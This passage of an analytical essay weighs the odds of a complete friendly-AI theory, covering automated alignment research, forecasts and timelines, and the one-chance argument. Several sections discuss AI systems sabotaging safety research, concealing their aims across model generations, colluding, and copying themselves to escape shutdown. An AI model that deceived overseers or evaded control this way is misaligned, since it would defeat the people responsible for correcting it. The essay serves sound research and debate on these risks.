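These are working techniques, the lowest of the four achievements described in section 1. They also depend on people having noticed a fault and built good tests for it. The agents have no score to improve for a fault that nobody has seen yet, and when they trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

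### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do when no program can score the work. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate funds for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

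They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments, which most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

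The agents could also call on AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later named. When a reviewer attacked the basis of a paper, the agent usually added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviewers to guide the training of better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

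Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Companies have since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test, so this result may soon be out of date. For now, it suggests that AI systems are closer to carrying out the work than to choosing the right question, and nobody has yet posed precise questions for much of the missing theory.

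Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a four-level scale of automation proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. It places the laboratories' current uses of AI in safety research on the lowest level, where people design the process and AI systems do some of the tasks.

### Carlsmith's case for automation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for optimism. He proposes that people first aim for AI systems that safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and probably much easier. If people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build these research systems, and would then have a great deal of fast, expert help with the remaining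 work.

Carlsmith thinks that the main obstacle, apart from AI systems deliberately sabotaging the work, is judging what they produce. He distinguishes research by how people can check it:

- Some work aims to improve a number, as the agents of Chen and colleagues did.
- Ordinary science also requires interpretation, but experiments and mathematical proofs keep it in check.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue about whether an answer is right.

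Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, and expects a safe superintelligence to need the third as well. A single piece of work can involve more than one kind. He lists logical induction as conceptual research, although a computer could check its proofs. People had to decide that a good reasoner is one that no efficient trader can exploit without limit, because no proof could settle that question.

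His solution is to use automated experiments to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help those readers catch them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. If AI systems trained on easy problems behave well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that they will also behave well on problems nobody can check.

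This seems the most promising route to a theory, because it directs the fastest kind of research at the main bottleneck. But each experiment needs a case where someone already knows the answer, and nobody knows the full specification of human good. Carlsmith accepts that these experiments are harder to run in philosophy. He thinks people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, but acknowledges that even research at the level of the best human experts might not solve the alignment problem.

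### Theories that are subtly wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that people would notice when automated research had gone wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that developers could end up with a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system even if the AI systems doing the research had no hidden plan to cause harm.

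Part of the problem is that developers train AI systems by rewarding work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those the judges miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might put the purpose of a secret test in the name of a file that the tested model can read.

A large body of automated research may also look stronger than it is. If five studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous fault, and they fail independently, all five will miss it only one time in 100,000. If all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may all miss it one time in ten. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists usually discover such errors when a later experiment fails, but that this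 may be too late if the error has led someone to release a misaligned superintelligence.

People could use an AI system's proofs without trusting the system, because a computer can check them. A dishonest system could waste people's time, but it could not get a false proof past a sound checker. But checking a proof does not show that its definitions are right. An AI system might give a flawless proof that a machine will never cause a human death, even though the machine would be free to keep everyone unconscious. Somebody has to notice that the definition of harm leaves this out.

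More candidate definitions of human good would not help much without a better way of judging them. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 definitions, one of which is right, and human judges accept the right one and 1% of the others. They will accept about eleven, so an accepted definition has only a 9% chance of being right. If the systems propose ten times as many of the same quality, the judges will accept ten times as many and the chance will still be 9%.

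Carlsmith answers that people rarely judge work only by reading it. They also consider who produced it and how, and trust a colleague partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. Experiments on a model's behaviour and internal workings might justify similar trust in an AI researcher. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such methods are the leading candidates, but consider them unsolved research problems. Automation would then depend on first solving part of the alignment problem.

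### Philosophical skill

Wei Dai, who had compared MIRI's task to philosophy in 2013, later argued that AI systems may become good at technical work long before they become good at philosophy. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators of the time drew impressive landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, because their training data had too few clear pictures of hands. Developers could expect to fix this, since anyone can take more photographs, anatomists understand hands, and bad hands are easy to spot. Good philosophy is also rare in the training data, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, explain exactly what makes it good, or easily tell whether a model has improved at it. Wei Dai later added that AI systems had become much better at drawing hands, which fits his argument.

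One commenter replied that models might learn philosophy from books and human feedback, and that people would not hand power to systems they knew to be bad at philosophy. Wei Dai was less confident that people would withhold power. He also feared that AI systems would become skilled at persuasion, leaving people unable to resist bad philosophical arguments.

One proposal from the 2013 debates was that AI systems could predict what human philosophers would conclude, instead of doing philosophy in their own way. A critic objected that any system able to predict the result of a century of someone's reflection would probably already be superintelligent in other fields, and so too dangerous to use. The proposal's defender had smaller questions in mind, such as which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. Predictions like these would save time, but people would still have to do most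 of the philosophy.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. The first is that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI systems could do it quickly, but this covers only how fast they can produce arguments, not how fast anyone can check them. The second is that superintelligent systems could devise clever ways to produce good AI philosophers, but that would be too late for a theory that people need before superintelligence exists. The third is that AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will always be bad at philosophy, but it doesn't show when AI will become good at it.

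Carlsmith wrote in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that sufficiently advanced systems will probably be able to do philosophy well by default. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in a way that people would endorse on reflection. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new situation, so a highly intelligent system might not extend it as humans would.

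His main example is manipulation. An AI system that is trying to avoid manipulating someone, and can predict how that person will react to anything it writes, could ask them which kinds of influence are acceptable. But if it can predict that one wording will get a yes and another a no, it chooses the answer when it chooses the wording. Asking people is the usual way to check a claim about their values, and it stops working once the system becomes very capable.

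It therefore seems unwise to assume that work on values will speed up as much as mathematics has. Work on values would probably still speed up somewhat, since AI systems can already find objections and test definitions against unusual cases.

### A nearer deadline

AI systems that speed up safety research will also speed up research on more powerful AI, and so bring the deadline closer. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away at today's pace. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, it arrives in two years, and safety researchers get the same 20 years' worth of work done before then, so the speed-up doesn't improve their chances.

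| Scenario | Time until superintelligence | Safety work done, in years at today's pace | Chance for one part | Chance for five independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 years | 20 | 11% | 1 in 57,000 |
| All research ten times as fast | 2 years | 20 | 11% | 1 in 57,000 |
| Safety research only five times as fast | 2 years | 10 | 6% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| All research ten times as fast, but developers wait eight extra years | 10 years | 100 | 45% | 1.8% |

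Safety research may speed up less than capabilities research. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can measure their progress and can usually recover from a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the half-hour runs in their study. However, Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities work. If a chip shortage slows the development of stronger systems, safety research could go faster for a while.

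Developers can also spend more of their AI labour on safety, or delay building stronger systems while the research continues. Carlsmith regards such restraint as extremely important even if automation succeeds. In the last row of the table, the eight years of waiting account for the rise in the chance for one part from 11% to 45%. Throughout those years, every leading developer would have to refrain from building a superintelligence that its own AI researchers could help it build.

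## What probabilities have been given, and how far can they be trusted?

Many people have given probabilities for how superintelligence will turn out, and a few have given them for alignment research, but almost nobody has estimated the chance that a complete, implementable theory of friendly AI will exist by 2100. Most published figures are about related claims, so it isn't obvious what each one implies for the theory.

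### Early estimates

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, did not recommend Yudkowsky's organisation. He imagined a team that has a formal argument that its AI will be friendly, believes the argument is airtight, and has had it checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He gave a more than 90% chance that switching on this AI would turn out as badly as switching on an unfriendly one.

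Karnofsky gave several ways this could happen. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as often happens in cryptography. The definition might capture the designers' values exactly, but those values might prove disastrous in an unforeseen way. The machine's model of the world might have a flaw that shows only after the machine has changed its surroundings. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the result.

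Karnofsky's estimate is about theories that experts accept, some of which will be wrong. In section 5's example of 1,000 definitions of human good, the judges rejected 99% of the wrong definitions, yet only about 9% of those they accepted were right. So his figure is compatible with a correct theory being very likely to work. The figure depends on how many wrong theories get past the reviewers, and he had no data on that.

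The LessWrong user who wrote *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) gave a more extreme estimate, putting Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in a successful friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Another user tried to reconstruct the figure by assuming only a 1% chance that general AI would arrive in the near future, and ten critical roles filled at random. One in a billion would then require 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky, but only about 3.3 million people worked in computing and mathematics, and perhaps one in 100 of them had heard of friendly AI.

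The critic answered that mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, and that the calculation ignored the chance that someone would build an unfriendly AI first. The second point is correct, but it does not justify so low a number. If 33,000 people compete for ten places and the whole field has a 1% chance of success, each person's chance is about 3 in a million, roughly 3,000 times the critic's upper limit. The critic later declined to give a new number and added a note to the post saying that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

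When somebody on LessWrong asked more generally about the chances of achieving friendly AI, the replies included "exactly zero", under 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and, apparently as a joke, 100%. The answers varied so widely partly because people were answering different questions: some assumed that superintelligence would arrive and others did not. The person who said 25% called it a gut feeling. The person who said 50% thought the best hope was that friendly AI would turn out to be quite easy, in which case nobody would need much of a theory.

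### Forecasts of a solution

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has more exact questions. On 17 November 2025, the median forecast for its question *Will the control problem be solved* was a 1% chance of a solution before "weak" general AI, an early form well short of superintelligence. The mean of the 212 forecasts was 4.5%, so some users were much more hopeful than the median. This is the closest anyone has come to forecasting the second proposition from section 1, that the theory exists in time to use. The question's deadline is earlier, because weak general AI will arrive before superintelligence. But it also requires less than a complete theory, because someone could solve the problem of controlling an AI without knowing what it ought to aim at.

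*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) is a Metaculus question about OpenAI's four-year Superalignment goal, posted in the month the company announced the goal. In September 2025, when the question had 215 participants, forecasters gave a 1% chance of success by 30 June 2027, and Metaculus still showed 1% on 6 June 2026. OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team by then, so the figure may reflect the end of the project as much as the difficulty of the problem. It also concerns only one company and a date 73 years before 2100.

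A third forecast is easy to misread as the probability that alignment techniques will work, but it predicts a share of experts. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), users predict how many experts will consider the alignment techniques of the day sufficient. The median was 30.6% on 4 July 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 15.8% to 51.5%. By 6 June 2026 Metaculus gave 19.8%. A forecaster who is certain that a fifth of the experts will be satisfied would enter 20%, however likely they think the techniques are to work. The fall between the two dates may mean little, since only 33 people had made a forecast in 2025. A technique that satisfies experts in 2029 would still be on the lowest rung of the ladder of achievements.

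### Estimates of the outcome

Far more people have estimated the probability of the third proposition, that superintelligence turns out well. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk in February gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One critic wrote that the organisers had mainly invited people from one cluster of opinion, which he thought made up perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. Some did not count a future in which machines are in charge but still act on human values, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped to bring about.

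Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that they or their owners will permanently reduce humanity's prospects in some other way, or that a war or engineered disease will do so first. Assuming AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. In the future he thinks most likely, AI systems as good as the best human researchers help people build reliable tests for deception in the 2030s, although nobody ever fully understands how the systems work inside. People then trust superintelligences to do the remaining alignment research, so superintelligence arrives before a complete theory of friendly AI, and the outcome is still good.

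David Dalrymple, who helped write the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, has come closest to estimating the outcome without a complete theory of friendly AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Extinction is only one kind of bad outcome, so his estimate of the chance of a good one could be well below 92%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer.

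An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, tried to isolate the effect of research by asking respondents to compare the real future with one in which 10,000 well-organised researchers spend 200 years on technical safety before general AI arrives. The answers show how much respondents expected those two million researcher-years to help, but not whether anyone expected them to produce a complete theory, since the work might help by producing many partial measures.

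| Source and date | Claim | Estimate | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong critic, 2010 | Yudkowsky plays a critical role in a successful friendly AI project | Under 1 in a billion | One person's part in the work |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | An AI whose friendliness experts have checked turns out badly | Over 90% | The outcome, given an accepted theory |
| LessWrong thread, 2013 or later | People achieve friendly AI | 0% to 100% | The outcome, mostly |
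| Metaculus, 17 November 2025 | Someone solves the control problem before weak general AI | 1% | A theory in time, with an earlier deadline |
| Metaculus, 6 June 2026 | OpenAI announces a solution by 30 June 2027 | 1% | One company's announcement |
| Metaculus, 4 July 2025 | Share of experts in 2029 who find techniques sufficient | 30.6% | Expert opinion of techniques |
| Metaculus, 6 June 2026 | The same share | 19.8% | Expert opinion of techniques |
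| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) | The outcome, from any cause |
| Alexander, 2026 | The first unstoppable AIs want humanity gone, or humanity's prospects suffer permanently in another way | 44% (combined) | The outcome |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | AI causes extinction, with no further progress on alignment | 5–8% | The outcome without a theory |

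No row gives a probability for the first proposition, that a complete theory will exist by 2100. Nor can anyone work one out from the estimates of the outcome, because the result depends heavily on the chance of a good outcome without a theory, which nobody knows to within five percentage points. For example, Alexander's figures imply a 56% chance that things go well. Suppose a theory would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. If the chance without a theory is 50%, the formula in section 1 gives the theory a 15% chance of arriving in time. If the chance without one is 55%, the formula gives the theory only about a 3% chance.

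### When is the deadline?

The estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are more useful, because they indicate how long theorists have. They differ a great deal, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which half of the median dates for the automation of all tasks or occupations fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The safety leaders gave a median of 2033 for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034, and expects it to take about ten more years before AI could pack a century of technological progress into one year.

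The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster progress and has revised its dates repeatedly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a stronger milestone in 2027, the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down.

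Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that others have moved in the same direction. According to a Japanese article carried by Head Topics (2026), Paul Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. The article adds that METR could not publish all the data behind its estimate. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 but thinks that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

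A median date doesn't show how much chance a forecaster gives to much later dates. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, in January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2165. So even two of the people best known for expecting superintelligence soon gave at least a 10% chance that it would not arrive this century, though they may give a lower chance now.

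That remaining chance matters a great deal to the theory. Suppose there is a 75% chance that superintelligence arrives in ten years and a 25% chance that it does not arrive before 2100. If a complete theory has a 0.2% chance of existing within ten years and a 7% chance by 2100, which are the more generous figures from the historical record, then its chance of arriving in time is

0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 7% = 1.9%.

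More than nine-tenths of that total comes from the slow case. Raising the chance of an early superintelligence from 75% to 90% would cut the total to 0.9%. A government that delayed superintelligence for decades might therefore improve the theory's chances more than many extra theorists would.

A superintelligence built in 2036 that served people well would have 64 years to write down a complete theory by 2100. With a 75% chance of early arrival and Alexander's 56% chance of a good outcome, the chance of such a machine is 42%. Someone who is 99% sure that there will be no complete theory by 2100 must then think that the machine, if built, would have at most about a 2.4% chance of finding one. That is hard to believe unless no such theory exists, and the impossibility proofs do not show this. A pessimist who expects superintelligence soon should therefore doubt that a theory will come in time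 to be used, but can leave open whether there will be one by 2100.

### How sure can a pessimist be?

Someone who is 99% confident should be wrong about once in every 100 such claims, but people are rarely that accurate. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, which are surely no harder than forecasting 2100, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time.

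Very high confidence can still be justified when a good model supports it. Someone who knows how many tickets are in a lottery can be far more than 99% sure that a particular ticket will lose. The theory pessimist has a similar argument, since a complete theory needs several separate successes and a single failure would prevent it. But the argument is only as good as its model. Suppose the model gives the theory a 1.9% chance of arriving in time, as above, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, perhaps because AI systems turn out to be good at philosophy. If the theory's chance in that case is 20%, its overall chance is 0.9 × 1.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.7%. More than half of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, and calculating the model's 1.9% more precisely would not reduce that part.

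On the LessWrong thread, someone objected to an estimate of 1% in this way. Professional forecasters make the same correction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described how Brendan Halstead adjusted the results of a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated programmer by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, mostly to allow for things the model might have left out. This roughly doubled the probability that there would be no automated programmer by the later date. Three months later he and his colleagues decided that progress was faster than they had thought, so a forecaster can allow for error without knowing its direction.

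People who warn against confident pessimism often cite famous mistakes. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for 50 years, and the two flew in 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. These stories show that experts can be wrong about their own subject, but not how often, because people rarely retell the cases where scientists correctly said that something would not happen. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* has the same weakness in the other direction, since it criticises Yudkowsky's record of confident predictions with examples it openly calls "cherry-picked".

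No proper record of forecasts exists for such distant events. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on long-range forecasters, and no way to know whether people who forecast the next year well can also forecast the next century. Eleven forecasters with strong short-range records also disagreed widely, giving estimates from 4% to 98% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if general AI arrives by 2070.

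Given all this, it seems reasonable to be between 90% and 98% sure that no complete theory will arrive in time. To be 99% sure, a pessimist would need the chance that their whole picture is wrong, multiplied by the chance of a complete theory in that case, to be less than 1%. Someone who has studied each part of the problem might be able to justify that, but a general feeling that the problem is very hard is not enough.

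### Who would decide that the theory had been found?

Forecasters usually settle a disagreement by waiting for the event, which works when everyone agrees beforehand on what the event is. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, for example, and according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have found one. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Few people could read even the shorter version, but a computer can check it, and there is no dispute about what the hypothesis means.

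A theory of friendly AI has no such test, because no computer can check whether its definition of human good is right. Forecasting questions therefore use a substitute, such as a company's announcement or a poll of experts. Each of the 1,000 definitions in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of being right, but the judges accept about 1.1% of them. A forecaster who correctly predicts acceptance would give a probability about eleven times the chance that a definition is right. The substitute could also err the other way, if somebody finds a correct theory and most experts reject it.

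Waiting to see how superintelligence behaves would not show whether the theory was complete either. It might behave well by luck or because of partial measures, and a wrong theory might cause no visible trouble for decades. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle a bet. One forum commenter compared the question to asking whether engineers had "solved" rocket alignment before the first flight to the moon, when what matters is whether the rocket gets there. He suggested forecasting the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes. That would be easier to measure, but it would be a forecast about the outcome rather than about whether anyone had a complete theory.

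Forecasters could get clearer answers by asking about the parts of the theory that can be tested. For example, they could estimate how likely it is that someone will publish, by 2035, a machine-checked proof that a useful agent never interferes with its off switch, under assumptions written down in advance. A series of such questions would show whether the technical parts are progressing faster than the historical record suggests. There would still be no question about specifying human values that anyone knows how to settle.

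## Can superintelligence be made safe without a complete theory?

A complete theory of friendly AI will probably not exist when superintelligence arrives. How bad that is depends on the chance that superintelligence turns out well without such a theory, which section 1 left open. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this chance is close to zero if companies build superintelligence with anything like their present methods. Many people who build today's systems think it is much higher, because they expect to find and repair faults along the way.

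### The one-chance argument

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. "Before", an AI cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. "After", it could do both. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, compares this to making a co-worker the dictator of a country. Someone could try him out as mock dictator of a town first, but the townspeople could still beat him up and remove him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

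Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing it can take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is not the one that matters. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power. But that prediction relies on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more intelligent, and nobody can test that theory in advance. Having several superintelligences police one another doesn't avoid the problem, because that arrangement also has to work the first time.

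Their example from physics shows how much evidence a wrong theory can have. Newton's mechanics is accurate to better than one part in 100 million for the kinetic energy of an object moving as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun. At 90% of the speed of light, the true kinetic energy is more than three times what Newton's formula gives. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. If aliens had threatened then to destroy the Earth unless humans delivered a package to another star at that speed, physicists would have failed despite centuries of successful predictions.

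Steven Adler, in a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that a misaligned superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, after which nobody could unplug it, so there might be no second chance. He concludes that the only safe way to build one is to be 100% sure of aligning it on the first try. No theory could provide that certainty, since every guarantee about the real world depends on assumptions that might be wrong.

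Yudkowsky and Soares ask for less than a complete theory. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he considered none of the difficulties impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, says that with a lot more time people could put themselves in a good position to build superintelligence safely. They think people still lack a solid understanding of how AI systems work, with theories that predict how a system will behave in new conditions. That understanding would be a large part of a complete theory, but not all of it. If people could reliably predict that a system would keep accepting correction as it grew more powerful, they would have answered the one-chance argument without defining human good.

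### Correcting flaws as they appear

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the main opposing case in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He thinks the book treats differences of degree as sharp divisions. People can use and improve Microsoft Windows even though nobody fully understands its tens of millions of lines of code and people still find security holes in it. AI abilities have also grown steadily and unevenly, so different skills will pass the human level at different times. Meanwhile, people will have better AI systems to help defend themselves.

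Barak extends the story about Bob by arguing that in practice there will be many generations of Bobs, doing the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. A dishonest Bob would have to hide his aims perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects people to see growing failures instead. He accepts that they might explain those failures away. He also accepts that if every AI in a heavily automated world turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to human extinction, but he writes that people would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

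*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* sets an easier target, arguing that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. A system that reliably complies with reasonable instructions would not need a complete specification of human values, which is the part of a complete theory least likely to be achieved. But its users could still have bad aims, so compliance alone would not make it friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

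One reply to Barak was that gradual progress still has to cross the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not show that a method will fail. That is true in general, but crossing this gap gives a misaligned system a new reason to misbehave, because an attempt to take over has become likely to succeed.

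Barak also doubted that a dishonest model would wait for a later one to take over, because it would have to care only about taking over and identify closely with its successors. This is a good argument if successive models have different goals, because an early model would then have a reason to act before it was replaced, and a failed attempt would warn people. A third commenter replied that correction might not work if the dishonest models are allied. In this scenario, models can reliably conceal their aims above one level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers can catch and study the less able models, but what they learn has to remain valid up to the higher level. Between the two levels, honest and dishonest models behave identically, so years of good behaviour are no evidence either way.

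Both sides' predictions depend on how well people can detect faults. Suppose there are 20 generations of AI between now and superintelligence, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault. If people catch 95% of those faults, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 10%. If they catch 95% in the first 14 generations but only 10% in the last six, because the systems have learned to hide their faults, the chance rises to 47%. An undetected fault need not be fatal, but those in the last few generations are the most dangerous.

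More time to work on nearly human-level systems would also help. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimated that three years of such work, before anyone had a clear superintelligence, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, reducing a 90% chance to 30%, for example. The estimate is a guess, but researchers would certainly learn more in three years than in three weeks.

Researchers might also have help from AI. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman of Anthropic writes that if adequate safeguards exist for broadly superhuman systems, it will probably be because AI systems sped up safety research beforehand. Under this plan, each system only has to be safe and capable enough to help people secure the next. But the research may contain errors that nobody notices, the difficulty Bowkis and colleagues described. Bowman also still expects a deadline by which researchers must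 have solved the main problems.

These objections make near-certainty of disaster hard to defend, though they do not show that superintelligence will be safe. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. If the three are independent, being 98% sure of disaster requires being about 99.3% sure of the pessimistic answer to each. Being 80% sure of each gives a 51% chance of disaster. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that a takeover is plausible but that the case for putting its probability above 98% is weak.

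### Better odds without a guarantee

The argument that only a full theory can save people is older than the book. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Ben Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear written version, so he reconstructed it himself. In his reconstruction, an AI without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and because the vast majority of possible designs do not fit human values, the result probably will not either. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. As section 3 noted about a similar argument, designers do not pick at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that today's training methods give developers very little control over which mind they get.

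Two years later Goertzel and Joel Pitt wrote that nobody could guarantee a friendly AI, but that people could make one "significantly more likely than not". They listed nine ways to improve the odds. Developers could teach an AI ethics through long interaction with people, give it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They could also create a community of AIs that support one another. Goertzel and Pitt recommended building advanced AI sooner, before people who cared less about ethics had the technology to rush ahead.

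This is a sensible way to think about a problem with no guaranteed solution, but Goertzel and Pitt did not estimate how much any of their measures would help, and some could do harm. AIs that support one another may also cooperate against their developers, and hurrying leaves researchers less time to find faults.

In the forum debates of 2013, Joshua Fox compared a perfect solution with a partial one. In his example, people have a 10% chance of finding a method that makes superintelligence fully safe, or a 40% chance of finding one that is 40% safe. The partial method is the better aim because it gives a 16% chance of safety overall (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% for the perfect one.

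The sum assumes that failing to find either method means certain disaster. If there is a chance b of a good outcome anyway, the two totals are

aiming for full safety: 0.1 + 0.9b

aiming for partial safety: 0.16 + 0.6b.

These are equal when b is 20%. If b is 30%, aiming for full safety gives 37% and aiming for partial safety gives 34%. A method that is 40% safe adds little when the chance without it is already 30%, but a perfect one adds a lot. So the partial method is better only if b is low. With a 2% chance of finding the full theory in time, the low end of the range suggested in section 6, the partial method is better until b reaches about 37%.

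Fox's calculation also assumes that people must choose one aim. If they can pursue both without weakening either, and use the partial method if the theory fails, the chance of safety when b is zero is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16, or about 24%. The calculation also covers only one use of the partial method. If two superintelligences must both be safe and their failures are independent, the partial method's chance of success falls from 16% to 6.4%, below the 10% for full safety. A partial method is most useful when people need it to work only a few times or can survive its failures.

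### Anthropic's three scenarios

The chance of safety without a theory also depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so they shouldn't build one.

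Anthropic proposed research that would be useful in all three scenarios and did not say which was most likely. It expected its work to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and warn the world. It added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone built a very powerful system.

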